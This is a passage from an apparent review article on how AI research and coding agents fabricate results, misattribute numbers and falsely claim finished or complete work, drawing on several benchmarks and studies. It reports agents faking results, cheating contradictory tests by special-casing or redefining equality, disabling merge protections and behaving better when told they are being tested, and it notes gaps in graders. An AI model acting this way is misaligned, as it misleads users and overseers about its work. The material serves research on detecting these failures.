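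In the clearest case of a false claim, the agent was reproducing PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. Nine of the runs used simulated walking and running robots, whose joints need continuous control, and all nine crashed. The agent still claimed success at continuous control in its report, based only on CartPole, a simple balancing game in which the only choices are to push left or right.

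The paper also reports that an agent replaced a learned component with a lookup table. The system was meant to find relevant documents and then write an answer with a language model. According to the main text, the answering component failed to compile, and the agent substituted exact string matching, which reproduced the expected scores with no training. A lookup table could do that if it already held the answers. But according to the appendix, the language model in the same run answered from memory when the document search failed, and got 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. Because these accounts conflict, the case is weak evidence that agents make this substitution.

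In five of the 17 runs, the only problems were missing parts or misnamed output, so 17 out of 30 is not a rate of fabrication. Scaling down an experiment is also fine if the plan permits it or the report discloses it. The plan for one reproduction, of a text-search method called DPR, assumed a laptop graphics card and explicitly allowed smaller batches and fewer passes through the data.

ABE-Ralph tries to define acceptable changes before the run. A contract file lists the paper's claims, the datasets, the baselines, the required parts of the method, the expected scores and the computing budget. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may halve the batch and add up the gradients from two batches before each update, which leaves the training nearly unchanged, but it may not shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side. An early step searches for the real dataset and blocks the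 agent from creating a synthetic one.

After the run, the system makes three checks. The first concerns the numbers. If *m*ₜ is the reproduced score of the method, *m*_b is the reproduced score of the baseline, and an asterisk marks the original paper's values, the result must satisfy

sign(*m*ₜ − *m*_b) = sign(*m*ₜ\* − *m*_b\*) and |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ\*| / |*m*ₜ\*| ≤ ε.

In the first check, the method must beat the baseline if it did in the original, and its score must be close to the original score. For DPR, the expected score in the contract is 0.78 on one measure. The tolerance is 5%, so a reproduced score of 0.75 passes because it is 3.8% lower. In the second check, a language model compares the report with the paper's claims and looks for shortcuts. In the third, a program parses the code and looks for the required components. A run must pass all three checks.

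An agent can read the target in the contract and could pass the first check by writing 0.78 into the results file. The algorithm in the paper's appendix is even more lenient than the formula, because it confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method but doesn't compare the values. According to the appendix, the code check looks for the required components in the main script, so an unused component could pass. Catching a false result therefore depends mostly on the language model.

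In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, the average quality score was 44.2 with all three checks: a language model's review, a code check and a number check. The score fell by 5.5 points without the review, 1.6 without the code check and 0.7 without the number check. However, they removed the checks by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts, and the score measures overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show how many false results each check would catch.

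### Placeholder files from current models

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on much newer models than those in MLR-Bench. It gives agents real tasks from building engineering, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building. Its pilot study covered eight tasks and six models, three from the Claude 5.5 family and three from GPT-5.6, each at three levels of reasoning effort. With clear task descriptions, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers who had originally done the work.

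Two tasks show what happened when agents lacked a tool they needed. In one, agents had to download weather data, but the environment for the GPT models had no network access. In nine runs, they filled the required files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks and earned 50 points each. In the other task, agents had to simulate a building's energy use with the program EnergyPlus. In eight runs, they delivered results from a simplified substitute, along with a dummy file in place of the packaged simulation model.

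Jiang and colleagues say that stronger models make such failures less visible, but their data don't really test this. Nine is the number of runs that three GPT models at three effort levels make on one version of a task, so the smallest model probably filled in placeholders just as the largest did. The results also don't show that Claude is more honest, because the Claude agents had network access. On the simulation task they searched the machine, found a working copy of EnergyPlus and scored 100 in every run with a clear task description. Jiang and colleagues say the affected runs need repeating in a properly configured environment. They describe only the files, not whether the agents mentioned the substitution in their messages. Still, their account shows that models from 2026 will hand in a complete-looking set of files when they could not do the work.

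### The first AI Scientist

Invented numbers have appeared in fully automated research papers from the start. In 2024, Sakana AI announced the first version of its AI Scientist as a system that could carry out the whole research process. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently with GPT-4o in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to make recommendation algorithms more energy-efficient and gave it two ideas, and it added ten of its own.

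Five of the twelve experiments never ran because The AI Scientist could not fix its own coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of these contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. One experiment compared two methods of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly splitting the data. The new method was meant to save computation by varying the number of splits, and its design meant it could not give better accuracy than the old one. The AI Scientist planned to test two to five splits but always used two, and it did not re-run the old method. Its results still showed the new method outperforming the old one. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

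The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious faults. The evaluation used one small dataset and one starting template, so the exact counts don't mean much.

The AI Scientist dropped an idea if its code never ran, so a complete failure produced no paper. MLR-Bench required a paper for every task, which may explain part of the high rate of fabrication there, because an agent that has to write a paper about a failed experiment has more reason to invent results.

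### Whether training rewards finished-looking work

Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude Code prioritizes complete, error-free output and has learned to get around obstacles by generating plausible results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* similarly attributes fabrication to "task-completion pressure" rather than a lack of ability. Both explanations are hypotheses from reading transcripts.

There is a plausible way for training to cause this. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report that looks finished, 0 for an honest report of failure, and −*c* for a fabrication that it detects. If it detects a fabrication with probability *p*, then fabricating a result for an impossible experiment earns an average of

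(1 − *p*) − *pc*,

while honesty earns 0. Fabrication pays whenever *p* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). If the grader gives a detected fabrication the same zero as an honest failure, then *c* is 0, and fabrication pays unless the grader catches every case. If the penalty is as large as the reward, the grader has to catch more than half. The Buildrix scoring script, which gave 50 points to placeholder weather data, would be a bad grader to train on.

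Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same agent, one with a grader that rewards honest reports of failure and one without, and counting the results each one fabricates. Two studies test parts of the hypothesis.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. It took existing tasks, each with a written specification and automatic tests, and changed the tests to contradict the specification. For instance, if the correct answer was 2, the altered test required 3. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on one set of realistic software tasks, and 2.9% of the time on a set of simpler, single-file problems with the same kind of change.

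Agents used some ingenious methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefining the "equals" operator so that every comparison came out true. This is hard to do by accident, because an agent that writes a special case for one test has noticed which answer would pass and that the normal code doesn't produce it.

The agents also cheated more when they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. Their average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The effect is small, but it resembles what happens when an agent's training run crashes, its repairs fail, and it invents a result.

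The wording of the instructions could greatly change how often agents cheated. On the simpler problems, every version of the prompt prohibited changing the tests. With the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on contradictory tests. The strictest version, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, lowered the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the realistic tasks, a strict prompt helped much less, but letting agents submit a request for human intervention cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

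These results suggest that the task's design may have caused at least some of the fabrication in MLR-Bench, because its prompt also combined a prohibition with a demand for finished work and gave the agent no explicit way to stop. However, Zhong and colleagues studied software tests rather than experimental results, so offering a way to stop might work less well for research agents. They also tested finished models, so they can't show that training caused the behaviour.

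*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the role of training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models learn to pursue a grader's approval instead of what their developers want. The two goals normally lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers changed what the models believed so that the goals would lead to different behaviour.

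Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of made-up documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. If the model follows only its developers' preferences, the first copy should keep the promise more often, and if it follows the grader, the second copy should.

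The researchers did this with an early and a late version from a single training run of o3:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more strongly. On average across 14 other coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at acting on any document it had read.

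This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to be dishonest when it believes dishonesty earns a higher score. It is not evidence about released models, because this training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The trend also varied between tasks, and none of the tasks involved reporting the results of a failed experiment. The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. A grader that reliably rewards admissions of failure might therefore greatly reduce invented results, at least with models that respond to graders this strongly.

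### Losing track of what was real

Another, more mundane cause of fabrication may be that agents are bad at keeping track of which numbers are real. At the start of a project, when the download still works, an agent may write a fallback like the one that generated random photographs, then forget about it. If the download fails a day later, the script switches to random data without an error. The agent sees what looks like a normal run and reports its accuracy, which is a serious mistake but not a deliberate invention.

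Handing work from one model to another can have the same effect. In two of MLR-Bench's three full-pipeline set-ups, Claude Code ran the experiments and a different model wrote the paper from a report, figures and a log of commands. If the word "simulated" appeared only in a code comment, the writing model was unlikely to detect that the results weren't measurements. The paper would then be false even if every model had described its input accurately.

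This explanation fits the PEGASUS run better than the incentive explanation. An agent trying to please a grader would be unlikely to choose a shortcut that made the method look 55% worse than a competitor. More likely, the agent was working around a failed download and didn't realise, or didn't consider, that the new experiment no longer tested the original claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that research agents may also defend mechanisms that their own data contradict, which is more a failure of reasoning than a way to hide a crash.

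Confusion doesn't explain every case. The agent with no access key must have known that no reply had arrived, because it wrote a fake one. An agent that fills a file with placeholders, as happened in the nine weather runs, presumably knows it has no data. If GPT-5 had failed to notice that its tests were impossible, the option to ask for human help would not have reduced its cheating so sharply.

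An agent's own explanation can't establish why it fabricated a value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the reasoning a model states need not reflect the process that produced its answer. An agent may call a fabricated value a "temporary placeholder" because it plans to replace the value, or because programmers usually write that comment next to such a line of code.

The two causes can also work together. Training that rewards finished output makes an agent more likely to write a fallback, since a script with a fallback rarely crashes. Poor record-keeping then makes the fallback's output more likely to end up in the paper. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the agent a file that labels every value as measured, simulated or missing. If the agent had lost track of which values were measured, most of the false claims should disappear. If it still reported simulated values as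 measurements, poor record-keeping would be a much less convincing explanation.

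## How agents check their own work and claim that it is finished

Agents often check their work before they hand it in by running tests, counting output files and rereading their drafts. These checks catch many crashes and missing files. They are much less likely to catch a mistake the agent made before it wrote the check, because the check often relies on the same list, code or assumption.

### Checks that share the agent's mistake

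Lee and colleagues found a clear example in the work of Claude Fable 5 on one of their research problems. The agent planned to test four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but it listed them only at 7 in its launcher, the script that starts the experiments. It then wrote a second script to check whether all the runs had finished, and this script took its list of expected runs from the launcher. The second script therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. In later reviews, the agent kept relying on this script and didn't go back to the plan.

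The agent needed to know whether every planned run had finished, but its checker only looked for unfinished runs among those that had been launched. It would have detected a crash in any of the 41 launched runs, but it could not detect a planned run that was never launched. A checker that read its list from the original plan would have reported that 41 of 45 runs had finished.

The same thing can happen when an agent checks a number. Suppose the photograph classifier's evaluation function loads the training images by mistake and returns an accuracy of 0.84. The agent writes a test that reloads the saved model, calls the function again and compares the two results. Both are 0.84, so the test passes. The agent has confirmed that the number is reproducible, but it hasn't measured accuracy on the test images. Writing a new evaluation function might help, but if the agent has misunderstood which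 folder holds the test set, it will probably repeat the mistake.

Agents also read too much into checks that they did run. In one coding session from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a count of the files and a note that the linter had applied no fixes, which the linter prints even when it finds problems. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the check ran on the old version, which was still running.

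Rereading has a similar weakness. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a test in which a model was given a mathematical proof with one deliberately flawed step and asked to sign off on the file. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none. The paper tentatively suggests that the model recognises a familiar argument and reconstructs it instead of checking what is on the page. If so, agents may be especially bad at reviewing their own papers, since they already know what the text is supposed to describe.

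### Fifteen open research problems

The 41-of-41 case comes from *Into the Unknown*, the largest test so far of whether agents' research papers match the work behind them. Its problems came from ten scientists, almost all with current or past posts at US national laboratories, and covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the paper it had to follow up, that paper's code and data, and a specification of the research direction, the conditions for success and the rules of conduct. The agents therefore knew in advance what the integrity rubric would test. They had no time limit, and for six of the problems they had eight high-end GPUs.

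Agents had several chances to find their own mistakes. When an agent ended its session, the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace and had it assess whether the submission was complete. They repeated this until the agent decided that the submission was complete, or for at most five rounds. By the judge's strict standard, only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the specification required. In 128, required files or records were inadequate, such as logs for each random seed and a plan written before the evaluation. A reader would need these to catch an error like the missing four runs.

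The judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. The last three columns of the table show how many submissions had each of the most common problems, and one submission can have more than one.

| Agent's model | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Paper and code don't match | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
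| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 21 | | 90 | 85 | 68 |

A submission had to pass every question, so some of the 114 may have had only one minor fault. When Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the questions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 problems and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six agents still passed on none, so the stricter threshold doesn't explain their zeros.

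Agents rarely invented results in their code. Only two submissions, one from Kimi K3 and one from GLM-5.3, presented hard-coded results as computed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analyzed the claims one by one and likewise traced most unsupported numbers to real values in the agents' files. Other problems included misreported baselines in 15 submissions and the use of held-out data during development in 23.

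The newest models did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the integrity questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%. GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain because it graded its own submissions. As with the completion checker, a model that grades its own work may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

To find out why the submissions failed, Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 trajectories, the full records of what the agents did. In 58, the agent was lenient in verifying its own work, either treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it cut down the task without permission.

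A behaviour found in 91% of trajectories can't explain much of the difference between good and bad submissions, and the researchers don't compare how often it occurs in each group. The audit does show that agents nearly always had a chance to find their mistakes. More time didn't seem to help. Across each agent's submissions on different problems, the researchers found almost no relationship between running time and the number of integrity questions passed.

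The second of these behaviours can occur without a false report. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its target for sample efficiency and did worse on all three new materials used to test it. The agent acknowledged these failures, wrote the paper around them and then checked that its experimental records were complete. They may well have been, but the method still didn't work. A human researcher who reported the same negative results would not have been dishonest, and Lee and colleagues object mainly that the agent stopped trying.

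### What "task complete" is worth

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests how much an agent's closing statement reveals about its work. Each of its 97 scientific tasks, in areas such as quantum chemistry and molecular dynamics, has fixed data and a list of required outputs. A separate grader for each task checks the files, numbers, figures and code. Apodex, which developed the benchmark, tested twelve models, and the best two completed 20 tasks each, or 20.6%. In Claude Code, agents ended 75.5% of failed attempts by claiming to have completed the task.

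An agent's claim that it has finished only slightly raises the chance that it succeeded. Among successful attempts, 90.1% ended with such a claim, according to Sina's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark. Ten models made 970 attempts in Claude Code, and their pass rates imply that 121 succeeded. About 109 of these successful attempts claimed completion, as did about 641 failed ones. The success rate was 12.5% across all attempts and 14.5% (109/750) among those the agent declared complete.

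The standard for success was strict, though. An attempt needed at least 99.9 points out of 100, and the best configuration averaged 87.9. Some of the false claims were near misses, and an agent that says it has finished when one figure lacks a label is not seriously misleading anyone. But according to Sina, agents also claimed completion in 61.2% of the attempts that scored below 50, and only 1.5% of failed attempts ended with an admission that the work was unfinished.

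### Claims about files the agent never opened

"Complete" is a vague word, and an agent may sincerely think its work qualifies. OverclaimBench, the benchmark in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tests a clearer claim, that the agent has read certain files. Its tasks are file reviews, not training runs. The agent may audit the security of a billing service, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet a set of mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's work from its backlog. Each collection contains 100 to 519 files, and the researchers confirmed that it fits into the context of every proprietary model they tested.

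A program counts a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools contains at least one line that occurs only in that file. An agent can get credit for a long file after seeing one line of it. An LLM judge then receives the agent's report and the list of untouched files. If the review was incomplete, the judge decides whether the agent disclosed the gap, left it out, or explicitly claimed to have read everything. This measurement doesn't require a judgement about the agent's intent. The prompts included a request to describe the scope of the review, so an agent that left out the gap also failed to answer the question.

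The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection to see what agents missed by leaving files unread. They tested twelve models with 20 runs of each task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
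| It missed files and didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of all reviews, 67.9% were incomplete, and in 80.4% of those the agent misled the reader by hiding or denying the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, and made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs. Claude Opus 5 never failed to mention the gap, but falsely claimed a complete review in 36 runs.

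Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The extra misses came from unread code, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose relevant lines they had fully read, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects than those that falsely claimed it was complete, but their readers knew there were files left to check.

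These rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require long, tedious reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. A research agent faces a similar task when it has to inspect the logs of 200 training runs and report whether they were all healthy. Some agents would probably skip logs without saying so, but OverclaimBench doesn't test this.

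Many research systems divide work between a lead agent and subagents, so the researchers also ran six of the models with delegation either required or forbidden. Requiring delegation reduced the number of reviews that missed at least one file from 342 to 195 out of 600, and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The overall number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty, which is right for incomplete reviews, but someone who uses such a system will care more about the overall number of misleading reports.

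OverclaimBench also gives some reason to doubt that rewarding honesty on a narrow set of training tasks will solve the problem. OpenAI found that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and attributed this to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate might have been higher without the training. But reading 240 proofs is tedious, not impossible, and a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

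### Why a study of real sessions found only 2%

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower rate. The study, from the AI research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions between developers and coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. An LLM judge looked for "overselling", which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

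Most of the gap probably comes from how "severe" was defined. A misleading claim counted only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was flagrant, as when an agent invented a test result. The judge's instructions, published with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, exclude honest mistakes but not invented claims. An agent that misread a log had some basis for its claim, so the judge should not mark it as severe. Uncertain cases count as not severe, and a second model argued against each severe verdict before it was accepted.

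By these rules, the 41-of-41 report would probably not count as severe, because the agent had a checker's output to support its claim and nothing went live. Most undetected failures of training runs would be excluded for the same reason. The 2% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often coding agents do something alarming, but not of how often their reports are wrong.

A second study of SWE-chat supports this explanation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 work reports, one per session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). This is about twenty times the rate of severe overselling in sessions from the same dataset. The researchers had no severity threshold, so they counted wrong technical explanations and small slips along with false claims of success. In a related set of cases, one agent reported 14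 pending to-do items when there were 10. The two studies used different samples, and the 37.2% applies only to the sampled reports, but sampling alone is very unlikely to produce a twentyfold difference.

OverclaimBench's 80.4% is higher still because it covers only reviews that the agent had left incomplete. In ordinary sessions, agents presumably finish many of their tasks, and claims to have completed those tasks are true. The researchers also chose tasks that encourage skipping files. Across all OverclaimBench runs, including the complete ones, 54.6% of reviews were misleading.

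None of this explains why Transluce's own sessions had so few severe cases. Its developers may have given clearer instructions or easier tasks, or used different models. Zhang warns against comparing models in this data because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Comparing the two sources has the same problem.

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check instead of passing it, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one, a code repository required another person's approval and a passing automatic check before anyone could merge new code. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own work and then switched them back on. A research agent could similarly loosen the threshold in its own test until a degenerate run passed.

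### Whether agents know that their reports are false

OverclaimBench's definition doesn't specify what the agent knew, but some of its results provide evidence about this. Agents disclosed the gap in about a fifth of incomplete reviews, so they can notice and report one. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that agents aren't just losing track of a few files, because false claims should then be much more common in nearly complete reviews.

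Agents may know about the gap and hide it, or they may just write what reviews normally contain. The proof experiment fits the second explanation better, because the agents there seemed to describe the document they expected. A lead agent may also believe a false summary from a subagent and pass it on. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can do this.

Models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent had to convert a set of software tests and deleted one that it could not get to work. Its reasoning noted the deletion just before it wrote a misleading summary, which ticked off the conversion as done and didn't mention the deleted test.

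Transluce's judging instructions include a different kind of example. An agent had to interview a user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent wrote in its private reasoning that the user had picked a particular option. It then saved a document of these "decisions" for other agents to follow. The agent doesn't appear to have been hiding something it knew, because the false belief was already in its reasoning. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up. The judging instructions still treat the case as severe because the empty replies gave the agent no basis for specific answers.

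Newer models may make the question harder to study. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post based on a few days of work, describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model seemed almost perfectly honest at first, and its explanations were convincing enough that the author suspected the automatic graders were raising false alarms. A closer look at the code showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from the ones it had used in its solutions, and that the differences mattered.

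The author also added one line to the prompt for one task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57% to 53%. The test covered only one task, and the author calls the results very tentative. But if a model takes fewer shortcuts when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour, it may also report its work more honestly in a benchmark than in a real research project.

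## Real numbers reported for the wrong experiment

An agent can finish every planned run, read each log correctly, and still write an incorrect paper by attaching a real measurement to the wrong experiment. Suppose the agent trains the photograph classifier once with the new learning-rate schedule, then finds a bug that let some test images into the training set. It fixes the bug and trains three more times with different random seeds.

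| Run | Code | Seed | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Test top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the fix | 1 | 0.836 | 0.871 | 0.952 |
| B | After the fix | 1 | 0.809 | 0.858 | 0.941 |
| C | After the fix | 2 | 0.824 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| D | After the fix | 3 | 0.803 | 0.855 | 0.938 |

Top-3 accuracy is the share of images whose correct category is among the model's three best guesses. Runs B, C and D had an average test accuracy of 0.812, almost the same as the old schedule's 0.81, so the new schedule made no clear difference.

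The agent could easily report a better-looking result. It could write that accuracy averaged 0.824 over three seeds, although 0.824 is the result of run C alone. It could also give the test accuracy as 0.858, which is run B's score on its own training images, as 0.941, which is a different metric, or as 0.836, which comes from the code with the bug. All four numbers are in the agent's files, but none is the new schedule's average test accuracy.

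### What researchers found in 18 papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for errors like these in the papers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark of open research problems. They started with the 540 released judgments, four for each of the 135 submissions. Of these, 450 ended in an integrity failure.

Papers failed the judge's questions about whether their descriptions matched the code 52% of the time, and its questions about whether their numbers traced to recorded outputs 38% of the time. The usual problem was that the paper described something slightly different from what the agent had done.

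The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They called a number "traceable" if a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. If the files gave the value only for something else, such as another dataset or model, they labelled it "wrong source". If nothing in the files supported it, they labelled it "not found".

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 had the wrong source and 6 were not found. Numbers with the wrong source made up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

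Some of these mistakes closely resemble the invented results above. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. A third presented one seed's result as the average of three.

The labels are fairly reliable, though both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after the first annotator had revised four labels to fit the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The original labels may therefore slightly understate the agents' errors.

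### Why searching for the number fails

Searching an agent's files for a misattributed number won't expose the error, because the number is in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this on two samples, and the search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one and 95% in the other.

A number that no experiment produced will often match something in a project's files by chance. Suppose the files contain 5,000 measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are about 1,000 three-decimal values in that range, so each one matches five measurements on average, and the chance that a given value matches none is below 1%. To test this, the researchers slightly changed the numbers in the papers, and the search still found 88% of the altered values somewhere in the files.

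The four-in-five figure is harder to interpret because the annotators' rules would put an invented number under "wrong source" if it happened to match an unrelated entry. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have copied the multiplier from a timer. It may have calculated the number without saving it, or made it up.

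The count alone therefore can't show that agents rarely invent numbers, but the specific mistakes are better evidence. A fidelity that matches the baseline's is hard to explain as a coincidence, and the researchers found matches with unrelated lines in only a few cases. The judge also rarely found hard-coded results. Misattribution is probably more common than invention in these papers, but the exact split is uncertain.

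### A checker that uses the context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It works in three steps and uses no language model.

**The program collects possible sources.** It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It then searches the result files and logs for values that round to the same number. It leaves out the agent's notes, code and paper, because a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also ignores large blocks of raw data.

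**It scores the context.** For a number in a sentence, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column header and caption. The program compares these words with the words that label the value in the file, including the file's name. If the paper's context has *c* different words, *k* of them also appear in the label, and the two together contain *u* different words, the score is

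*s* = *k* / √(*c* × *u*).

The program keeps the best-scoring source, which needs a score of at least 0.12.

**It tries nearby wrong values.** The program repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which it makes by moving the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if it scores higher than every decoy. Without this check, a wrong number could pass just because the files contain many similar results with similar labels.

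In one of the papers, an entropy of 0.8749 matched two entries. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

In the invented classifier runs, this method can accept a number from the wrong measurement. Suppose the files label each value only with the schedule and the metric, and the paper says "the new schedule reached a test accuracy of 0.858". Without short words, the context has five words: new, schedule, reached, test and accuracy. The label on run B's training accuracy shares three of them, which gives a score of 3/√(5 × 6), or 0.55. That easily passes the threshold, although the number was measured on the training images rather than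 the test images.

The decoys catch this error. One decoy, 0.862, is run C's training accuracy and has the same label, so it scores just as well. The program also does not certify the top-3 accuracy of 0.941, because the decoy 0.947 comes from run C.

But the program would certify 0.836, the result from the buggy code, because the label fits and no decoy matches anything. It would certify run C's 0.824 as a three-seed average for the same reason. It can't detect a wrong seed or code version if the file's labels don't record them. It would also fail to certify a true statement that run B reached 0.809, because the decoy 0.803 belongs to run D.

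### How well the checker works

The researchers fixed the main settings before they labelled any numbers. The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. It did about as well on papers they had set aside until the rules were final, with 27 of 29 correct. But it certifies only 23% of the numbers in a typical sample of papers, after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample.

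Failing the check is weak evidence that a number is wrong. Of the 126 labelled numbers that the program did not certify, 80 were traceable. With the same correction, the traceable share was 57% in the set-aside papers and 72% in the others. The program often misses true numbers because a sentence contains several results, which reduces the overlap in words, or because a log line with a vague label scores higher than the right source.

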